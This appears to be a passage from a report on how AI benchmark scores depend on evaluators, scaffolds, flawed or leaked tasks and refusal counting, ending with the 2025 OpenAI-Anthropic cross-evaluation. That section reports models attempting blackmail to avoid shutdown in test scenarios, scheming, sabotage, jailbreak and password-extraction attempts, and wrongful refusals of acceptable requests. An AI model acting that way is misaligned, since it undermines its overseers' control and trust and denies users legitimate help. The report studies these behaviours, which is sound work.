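Other developers' published scores on that benchmark have also been consistent with independent tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight models from 2023 to 2025, one per developer, with its own results and found no statistically significant differences. For each model, it divided the difference between the two scores by the standard error of its own score, with 1.96 as the threshold for significance. GPT-5's published score was 85.7% and Epoch's was 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points, which gives 0.55. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for its R1 model,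 and Epoch measured 71.7%.

Epoch's check would have missed modest inflation in any one score, because a difference had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. A paired comparison could have detected smaller differences, since both sides used the same questions. Seven of the eight published scores came from the models' developers (the score for Mistral's model came from an outside evaluator), and those seven averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. Even if that difference were real, it would be tiny compared with the disagreement about V4. Epoch checked only one benchmark and warns that the result may not apply to others.

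A developer that reports only accurate scores can still flatter its model by choosing which benchmarks to include. In CAISI's table, for example, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. On the other six benchmarks, V4 averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%. Someone who saw only those six would conclude that V4 had caught up with a model released two months earlier.

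However, the six benchmarks are poor at showing a gap. Three are nearly saturated mathematics tests, on which all four models scored at least 90%. The other three benchmarks in the table, CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, are harder and separate the models better. They also make up half of the total when CAISI's weighting is applied to all nine benchmarks, with 20% each for the first two and 10% for PortBench.

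It would also be unfair to accuse DeepSeek of hiding all three results, because CAISI does not release PortBench and DeepSeek could not have reported a score on it. Committing to benchmarks in advance prevents only one kind of bias. CAISI could not drop a test on which V4 did well, but people still had to decide that hacking should count as much as mathematics. That choice is sensible for a government office concerned with security, but much less so for a school looking for a maths tutor.

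### Larger gaps on private benchmarks

V4's results fit a wider pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compares open models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service, on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. From mid-2024 onwards, the result is nearly the same for Chinese open models alone.

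The method sets score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model passing it. This produced about 110 measurements. Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so the team used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether an untested model would probably have passed a threshold first, and then overruled some of its rejections.

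The team suspects contamination, or that open-model developers have trained towards the public tests. But there are other possible explanations, and several would exaggerate the private gap:

- Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower the scores.
- OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems.
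- Closed models receive the ARC puzzles through their own developers' services, so the puzzles may leak to those developers.

The hosting problem probably does not explain V4's low scores in CAISI's tests, since CAISI installed the model itself and matched DeepSeek's GPQA result. The evidence that V4 had trained on public tests is also weak. V4 fell from 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on the private PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini fell similarly, from 73% to 41%. Much of the drop may be because PortBench is harder for models of this strength. CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 also scored poorly, draws on challenges from a public training platform, so test secrecy cannot alone explain why V4 did well on some tests and badly on others.

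### Objections to the eight-month estimate

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, trace most of the gap in CAISI's ability scores to the same three benchmarks. They object that one, PortBench, is private to CAISI, one has an imputed score for V4, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public ranking. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check for the kind of harness fault that lowered Singapore's mathematics score, though publishing the test would soon spoil it. CAISI partly answers these objections by disclosing the scoring difference, the imputed result, the settings and the budgets in its report, which also includes the successful GPQA check. That check is evidence that the basic installation worked, but it does not test the agent scaffold that V4 used on PortBench and the hacking tasks.

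Brand and Lambert also think the scaffold was too simple. CAISI's agents had basic tools and a fixed budget, while developers train their models to work in fuller coding programs such as Claude Code. They point out that developers have moved Bun, a large software project, from one programming language to another, changing about a million lines, even though tests like PortBench suggest that models still struggle with such work. CAISI says it kept budgets and scaffolds the same so that the models could be compared. Better elicitation would probably raise every model's score, but it would shrink the gap only if it helped V4 more than its American rivals. Nobody has published that comparison for V4. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

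Another objection is that CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China. The Decoder says that the centre probably has a political agenda. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates DeepSeek Lags* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, describing CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". This is a reason to check the work closely, but not evidence of an error. The fixed set of benchmarks limits what a biased evaluator could do, and CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. The 2025 report, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found DeepSeek's models behind on cost as well as performance, but in 2026 CAISI found V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared their costs.

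Political influence could also affect which reports appear. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an order in June to stop publishing assessments of leading models. In August the congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department why the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders and why CAISI could not publish some assessments. The later items on NIST's public list that cover particular models are about GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese. Each of those reports could be accurate while the set gives a one-sided view of AI models' weaknesses.

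Before CAISI's report, Lambert had argued that a single "distance" between open and closed models hides where the differences are. The statistical model makes this problem worse because it gives each AI model a single ability score for all kinds of task. V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, including 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME-2025, yet the formula rates Opus 4.6 as more likely to solve any given problem, including in mathematics. V4's overall score of 800 points therefore understates its ability in mathematics and overstates its ability in hacking. CAISI also publishes the separate test scores, which are more useful to anyone with a particular task in mind.

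The estimation itself is also open to doubt. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six AI benchmarks and found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when there are few models or when their abilities are unevenly spread. CAISI had 35 models, while school examiners may have thousands of students. CAISI defends its version of the formula as simple and good at predicting results, but it doesn't name its estimation method, so the simulations can't show whether its ranking is affected.

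The formula is unlikely to be the main source of the disagreement, though. V4 is behind on the three hard benchmarks even in the raw percentages. The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses item response theory but gives a shorter lag on different benchmarks. According to Brand and Lambert, it has shown open models roughly three to seven months behind since January 2025.

### Later tests of V4 and its successors

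Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an answer for hacking only in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months before V4, on 70 short tasks. V4 did worse on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours. It scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 and was not a leading model for hacking even at release, so V4's lag on this exercise was more than seven months. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises, and says its limited elicitation probably underestimated open models slightly.

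CAISI's next full report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), covered an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It rates the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The lags in the table are the number of months between releases.

| Evaluator | Chinese model | Abilities tested | Approximate lag |
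|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro | Long network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long network attack | Almost 7 months |

A fall from eight months to six doesn't fit a widening gap, but it isn't firm evidence of a narrowing one either, because CAISI had changed its tests and that may explain some of the difference. The July report lists 15 benchmarks behind the overall estimate, and ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, is not among them. GLM-5.2 also had a result on ExploitBench, a new hacking benchmark that V4 had not taken. On seven of the eight benchmarks they shared, the two models scored within about two points of each other. On the eighth,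 CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39% against V4's imputed 32%.

The developer and the evaluator also disagreed again. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The report gives another reason to be cautious about small differences. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that fixed the format of answers in mathematics, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The largest difference between V4 and Opus 4.6 on any of the mathematics tests in May was 5 points.

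Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and bases its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The margin of error is wider because the benchmark has just 41 tasks, and it does not account for Kimi K3 possibly being better or worse at other kinds of hacking. The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave 21.4%, so scores can differ even when the evaluator, model and benchmark stay the same.

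Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 ranks first among open-weight models on Epoch's hacking index, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Headlines in the autumn seemed to conflict even more. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had shrunk to a record low of about 3%. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. A percentage gap and a lag in months can both be right. In CAISI's table alone, V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test and also 460 ability points behind.

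## One coding benchmark run under many setups

DeepSeek and CAISI got different scores for V4 Pro on the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists 80.6%, while CAISI measured 74%. The benchmark supplies the tasks and the tests that grade the solutions, but each evaluator has to build the rest of the setup.

### What the benchmark asks of a model

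OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Professional developers had checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and rejected 68.3% of them, mostly because the task description was too vague or the tests could fail a correct fix. The new benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects.

Each task begins with a real report, usually of a bug, that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix. It then works as an agent, searching files, running commands and editing code over many steps.

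When the agent finishes, the harness runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the repair has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, so a repair that passes nineteen tests out of twenty scores zero.

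Most of the repairs are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that an experienced engineer should need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks, and that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

### Why the score depends on the setup

The scaffold determines which tools the agent has and what it sees after each step. Evaluators also choose the prompt, the reasoning effort, the budget and the number of attempts. Three of them used these setups in 2026:

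| Evaluator | Tasks | Agent's tools | Limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 489 | Simple general-purpose agent | 500,000 weighted tokens |
| DeepSeek | Not stated | Command line, file editor | 500 steps, 512,000 tokens of context |
| Epoch AI | 484 | Command line, two editing tools | 2 million new tokens, 20 million reread |

The limits are hard to compare because they count different things. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so a long run involves far more reading than writing. CAISI counts each token the model writes in full, each token it reads for the first time at 23%, and all reading, including rereading, at a further 2%. Suppose an agent takes 60 steps, reads 100,000 tokens of new material and writes 50,000. Its history averages 75,000 tokens, so it reads 4.5 million in total:

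50,000 + 0.23 × 100,000 + 0.02 × 4,500,000 = 163,000 weighted tokens

If the agent works for twice as many steps at the same pace, the total reading quadruples and the run uses 506,000 weighted tokens, just over CAISI's budget. Epoch AI's limits would allow the same run, and DeepSeek's allow much more. An agent that took all 500 steps while its history grew steadily to 512,000 tokens would use over 2.5 million weighted tokens on rereading alone, five times CAISI's budget. DeepSeek doesn't say how often V4 needed that much.

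| Model | Developer's score | CAISI's score (± one standard error, where given) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6% | 73.6% ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4%, with a changed prompt | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | None, as OpenAI had stopped reporting | 81.0% ± 1.8 |

CAISI says that differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget probably explain its lower scores on this benchmark. It doesn't say how much each contributes.

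The gap also differs between models. For Opus 4.6 it is about 2 points, which chance could explain. For V4 it is 7 points, which chance alone is unlikely to explain, because the 95% interval is about 0.5 to 13.5 points if we treat the two scores as separate samples. In DeepSeek's table, V4 is level with Opus 4.6 (80.6% against 80.8%), but in CAISI's it is 5 points behind. Someone who took V4's score from DeepSeek and Opus 4.6's from CAISI would wrongly conclude that V4 was ahead.

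Reasoning effort also has a large effect on scores. In DeepSeek's tests, V4 scored 73.6% with reasoning switched off, 79.4% at high effort and 80.6% at maximum effort. CAISI also used maximum effort but measured 73.6%. Changing the evaluator lowered V4's score by 7 points, as much as switching off reasoning did in DeepSeek's tests.

"Averaged over several attempts" and "best of several attempts" are also very different measures. Suppose a model always solves 300 of the 500 tasks, never solves 100, and solves the other 100 half the time. A single attempt at each task gives a score of 70%, give or take about a point. The average of 25 attempts is still 70%, but the random variation shrinks to about 0.2 points. A scaffold that makes four attempts and always submits the best one would score almost 79%, because the model would fail all four attempts at a task it solves half the time only once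 in sixteen. Real scaffolds gain less because they have to pick an attempt without access to the hidden tests. Brand and Denain recommend watching the single-attempt score, which is closer to what users of coding tools experience.

### How developers changed their setups

Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their methods between releases:

- For the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, Anthropic used a prompt, a command-line tool and an editing tool.
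- For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic added a planning tool and ran 489 of the 500 tasks.
- For Claude 4, it removed the planning tool, ran all 500 tasks and turned reasoning off.
- For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 attempts, where Opus 4.5 had five. It also reported a score of 81.42% with a changed prompt.
- For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it went back to five attempts, at maximum reasoning effort.
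- OpenAI first tested GPT-4o on all 500 tasks with an outside scaffold called Agentless. From o3-mini onwards it used 477 tasks and averaged four attempts.

The same result can produce different scores depending on how many tasks are counted in the total. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's published scores, lists 63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Brand and Denain give 62.3%. Both figures are consistent with an average of about 311.5 solved tasks, divided by 489 for the first score and 500 for the second.

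OpenAI has described the best score as rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The first figure is GPT-5's score on 477 tasks and the second is Claude Opus 4.5's on 500. GPT-5's score on all 500 could have been anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on its results on the missing 23. Leaving out a few tasks usually changes a score much less than this range allows. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that removing the 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%.

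Epoch AI's own scores are not all comparable either. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly. Its default chart now leaves out the older results.

### What a change of scaffold does to a ranking

OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on an easier version of the benchmark ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold. The effect is smaller for newer models, but Epoch AI still found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

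If every model gained equally from a better scaffold, the ranking would stay the same. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of results from February 2026, shows that they don't:

| Model | SWE-Agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
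| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks second of these five models with two of the scaffolds and last with mini-SWE-agent. Its drop of 7.6 points is too large to put down to chance. With mini-SWE-agent it trails the three models it had led by only 2 to 3 points, which could be due to chance. The results therefore show that Sonnet lost its lead over those three models, but not that it became worse than them.

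Other agent benchmarks show similar effects. On CORE-Bench Hard, agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on this benchmark, CORE-Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code, with Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Claude Code was cheaper for both models, but it substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's.

An accuracy ranking can also hide differences in cost and speed that matter to a buyer. On CocoaBench, a test of general-purpose digital agents, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate with two scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw, but Codex cost less and was faster on average.

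The best scaffold also varies by benchmark. A results page from Princeton University, *Claude-3.7 Sonnet High (February 2025)*, reports that the model scored 54% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Agent, a specialised scaffold, and 24% with a generalist one. The SWE-Agent run cost $389 and the generalist run cost $73. On CORE-Bench Hard, the model scored 38% with the generalist scaffold and 24% with CORE-Agent.

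Some evaluators respond by running every model in the same minimal scaffold. SWE-bench does this on its "Bash Only" leaderboard, while its separate open leaderboard lets entrants combine any model with any scaffold. Vals AI, a private benchmarking company, also gave each model only a command line, to measure the model rather than the software around it. This makes the test more uniform but favours models that are good with command-line tools, as Vals AI acknowledges. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call tools at all in Epoch AI's earlier scaffold. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in that scaffold, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with the Agentless scaffold.

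According to Epoch AI, a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but finding out how much the best systems can do requires using leading products such as Claude Code. An evaluator who adjusts the scaffold separately for each model risks tuning it to the test.

Even with a fixed scaffold, the service that runs the model can change the score. Epoch AI considers the service the biggest source of errors in benchmarking, especially for new models. It sent the same science questions to several open models through different hosting companies and kept everything else constant. Some companies returned error messages or cut-off replies, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this experiment, and one did not receive the reasoning-effort setting correctly. The interface also matters for closed models, and OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when evaluators use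 its newer one.

### Faulty and leaked tasks

Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid. In a larger audit, described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

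The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the repair. For example, one test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions, so a correct repair with a different function name fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check for things the description did not specify. One task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

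The 59.4% figure is the share of audited tasks that are faulty, and OpenAI had picked those tasks because a model struggled with them. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini recited one repair after receiving only the task's identification number. This shows that some tasks had leaked, but not how many points the leaks added to any score.

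Leaks appear to affect scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

If all 82 flawed tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above 83.6%. CAISI has since measured 87.1% for Opus 4.8 and 89.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview failed only about 51 of the 489 tasks CAISI ran, so it must have passed at least 20 of the flawed tasks, even if all 11 that CAISI left out were flawed. It may have remembered the fixes for those tasks, or guessed what the tests required from each project's usual coding style. Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain the model's improvement.

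Faulty tasks also make it harder to tell strong models apart. Suppose 82 of 500 tasks are unsolvable, one model solves 90% of the other 418 and a better model solves 95%. The better model fails half as often on the sound tasks, but the overall scores are 75% and 79%, a gap that chance could explain. If the weaker model had also memorised the repairs for 25 of the faulty tasks, it would score 80% and rank first.

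OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. DeepSeek and CAISI have published SWE-bench Verified scores since then. Epoch AI still runs the benchmark but labels it "Flawed", and Vals AI has archived it.

The tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had four developers who maintain three of the projects review AI-written repairs without knowing who had written them. The developers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their reviews. The adjustment was needed because they accepted only 68% of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had adopted. Some rejected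 AI repairs did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written. The study does not show that the models, which were from 2024 and 2025, could not have met the standard, because they had no chance to respond to criticism as a human developer would.

### Wrong answer keys in MMLU

Question-and-answer tests have the same problem when their answer keys are wrong. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared twelve models' answers to 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

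These 63 questions are only 1.2% of the MMLU questions examined, but they don't include every wrong key. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys in the same set, and all twelve models had agreed against the original key in only 34 of those cases. Adding the 29 new errors gives 114 known errors, or 2.1% of the questions, so a model that answered every question correctly would score at most 97.9% against the original keys.

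An error that takes a point from every model doesn't change their ranking. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, found 107 questions that all twelve of its models missed. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of these, and for 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Only those 60 could have changed the order of the leading four, and removing all 125 doubtful questions left the ranking of the twelve models unchanged. Leaked coding tasks are more likely to distort a ranking, because one model may have memorised a fix that was not in another's training data.

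### When two scores may be compared

Two SWE-bench Verified scores are good evidence that one model is better than another at these tasks only if several conditions hold:

- Both models attempted the same tasks, and the evaluators counted successes and attempts in the same way.
- Both used the same version of the same scaffold, with comparable reasoning settings and a budget that rarely cut a run short.
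- Neither could look up the original repair. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the later history of each project's code for this reason.
- The difference is larger than chance would produce. For two scores near 80% on 500 tasks, that means about 5 points, or less if the evaluator publishes results for each task and readers can pair them.

If each developer used its own scaffold, the scores can still be used to compare the complete systems, but not the models alone.

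CAISI's July 2026 scores come close to meeting these conditions, because CAISI gave every model the same scaffold and budget. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. The interval for the difference is about 1.5 to 10.7 points, so Opus 4.8 was better on this benchmark in this setup. On CAISI's private PortBench, GPT-5.5 led by 78.0% to 60.7%. Leaked tasks might explain part of that reversal, as might the difference between repairing a bug and rewriting a whole program.

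## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Coding benchmarks measure what a model can do, but many safety tests measure how it tends to behave, such as whether it invents facts or helps a criminal. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests of this kind on the other's models. Both companies published their results on 27 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*.

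### Models, access and safeguards

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out the stronger o3-pro because it was incompatible with its testing tools. Both companies also ran their tests on their own models for comparison. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared.

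The testers used an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the models. The results therefore describe the models, not finished products such as ChatGPT, a distinction that heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* also makes. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards because they would have interfered with the tests. The models kept whatever caution they had learned in training.

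### What each company found

Anthropic's half of the exercise, described in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, relied heavily on automated audits. An agent built on Claude investigated each model 50 times, in sessions of about 100 turns. Anthropic's staff also wrote fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could do something harmful, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down.

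OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most of these measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse. They were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users who wanted to make drugs or bioweapons or plan terrorist attacks, often after just a direct request. However, IBTimes UK notes that the testers had given the models a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole conversation) that encouraged them to comply. Every model sometimes attempted blackmail when the scenario included a strong motive and a clear opportunity.

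OpenAI tested whether models obey the system prompt when a user tries to override it. In one test the system prompt contained a password, and users tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 when a user's request conflicted with the system prompt. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training.

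OpenAI also looked for scheming, meaning that a model breaks a rule in pursuit of a goal or lies about what it has done. It ran each model 100 times in each of 13 scenarios and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. With only 13 scenarios, the average could change a lot if different ones were chosen. A model that schemed every time in one scenario and never in the others would average 7.7%. OpenAI therefore also reported how many scenarios had rates at or near zero.

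### How refusals change a score

The largest differences came from OpenAI's tests of hallucination, the invention of false facts. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in these tests. One of the tests, SimpleQA, asks short factual questions with a single correct answer, and OpenAI ran it without web access. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer the SimpleQA questions, and they got more right than the Claude models did but also many more wrong.

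The better behaviour depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A answers 30 and gets 5 wrong, while model B answers 95 and gets 35 wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 25/100 = 25% | 60/100 = 60% | B |
| Errors, out of all questions | 5/100 = 5% | 35/100 = 35% | A |
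| Errors, out of questions answered | 5/30 = 17% | 35/95 = 37% | A |

A headline could accurately state either that B gives more than twice as many correct answers as A or that it makes seven times as many errors. Someone looking for leads to check would prefer B, because a wrong lead takes only a few minutes to rule out and a refusal gives them nothing to check. A business that sends answers to customers unchecked would probably prefer A. The error rate among answered questions matters most to someone who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it.

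A user can also put a price on mistakes. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and an error costs k points, the totals are:

A = 25 − 5k
B = 60 − 35k

The two models are equally useful when k is 35/30, or about 1.17. If an error does more harm than that, A is more useful. A benchmark that counts only correct answers, as Google's Humanity's First Exam does in its single-try score, sets k at zero, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

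A model can also do better than another on one error rate and worse on the other, as OpenAI's figures for questions about music and entertainment show. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of these questions and got 25% of its answers right. Opus 4 refused 62% and got 50% right. Out of 100 such questions, Sonnet would give about 5 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, and Opus about 19 of each. Sonnet therefore makes fewer errors overall, but its answers are half as likely to be correct.

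Across SimpleQA as a whole, OpenAI found roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers for o3, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so the Claude models' high refusal rates are not evidence that their answers were more reliable than o3's. If model A had matched B's ratio, its 30 answers would have included about 11 errors instead of 5. The Claude models made fewer errors mainly because they answered less often. They may have been able to answer fewer questions correctly and refused those where their confidence was lowest, or they may have refused many questions they would have answered correctly. A tester could find out by making the models guess at the questions they had refused.

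OpenAI's other hallucination test asked for facts about real people, sometimes as a short biography. On this test o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models, but again hallucinated more. The older GPT-4o did best. A single wrong detail made the whole response count as a hallucination, which penalises long answers. If a model gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a biography with ten details has about a 40% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.95¹⁰), compared with 5% for a one-detail answer.

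The two reports also use "refusal" for different behaviour. Anthropic counted cases in which a model wrongly turned down an acceptable request. In that test, o3 had the highest rate, about 4% in a set of extreme edge cases, while Sonnet 4 stayed below 1%. So o3 refused less often than the Claude models in OpenAI's report and more often in Anthropic's. These results don't contradict each other, because declining to guess a date of birth is different from declining a harmless request that looks dangerous.

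### Which way the biases point

Both companies warned against using the results as a ranking. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because the companies had different access to the models and each knew its own much better. The flaws they disclosed do not all favour the same company.

OpenAI built several of its tests around the weaknesses of its own models. For the test of conflicts between users and system prompts, human testers had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models fail, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude, which favours Claude. Suppose two equally robust models each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If testers keep only the 100 prompts that the first model failed, the first model fails all of them and the second fails about 10. Real models share many weaknesses, so the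 distortion would be smaller, but Claude's narrow lead over o3 on this test is still weak evidence that Claude is better.

The same bias affects SimpleQA and almost all the scheming scenarios. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for ChatGPT, and OpenAI developed those scenarios against its smaller reasoning models. The two companies' models schemed about equally often, but the scenarios probably put OpenAI's at a disadvantage, so OpenAI's models might have schemed slightly less often than Anthropic's on a neutral set.

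A developer's own tests can also make its models look better than they are, if it uses the failures found in those tests to improve the next version. OpenAI routinely runs the password test, so o3's developers already knew about this kind of attack, and Claude's may not have known it as well. The published results don't contain enough information to calculate how the two effects balance.

When a company tests another company's models, it usually underestimates their ability because it is less familiar with them. Most of Anthropic's tests used text-based scaffolds that did not follow OpenAI's advice for its API, which may have handicapped o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.5 does better on hacking tests if the harness condenses the history of a long task while keeping what matters. But lower ability can make a model look safer, because a model that struggles with its tools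 will also struggle to sabotage a project unnoticed. In Anthropic's tests, the Claude models succeeded at sabotage more often than OpenAI's, which Anthropic thought was mainly because they were more skilled as agents. After adjusting for general ability, Anthropic found o4-mini relatively effective at sabotage.

OpenAI also put its own models at a disadvantage by leaving "developer messages" out of its main comparison on one test, in which users try to get a maths tutor to give away the answer. These messages are an extra layer of instructions that a business can add through OpenAI's API, and Claude had no equivalent. With them included, o3 resisted more than 98% of the attempts and GPT-4.1 more than 75%. The scores without them are a fairer comparison of the models under the same conditions, but they understate how well OpenAI's models can resist in a product that uses developer messages.

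OpenAI's jailbreak test asked each model 60 forbidden questions, disguised in about 20 ways, and the judge model's mistakes lowered Claude's scores. In one case, a landlord wanted a respectable excuse for turning away families, old people and people with disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed, but the judge failed Opus 4 for explaining how to screen tenants lawfully. After reading many such cases, OpenAI concluded that grading errors caused most of the apparent gap between Claude and the higher-scoring o3 and o4-mini. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still clearly weaker.

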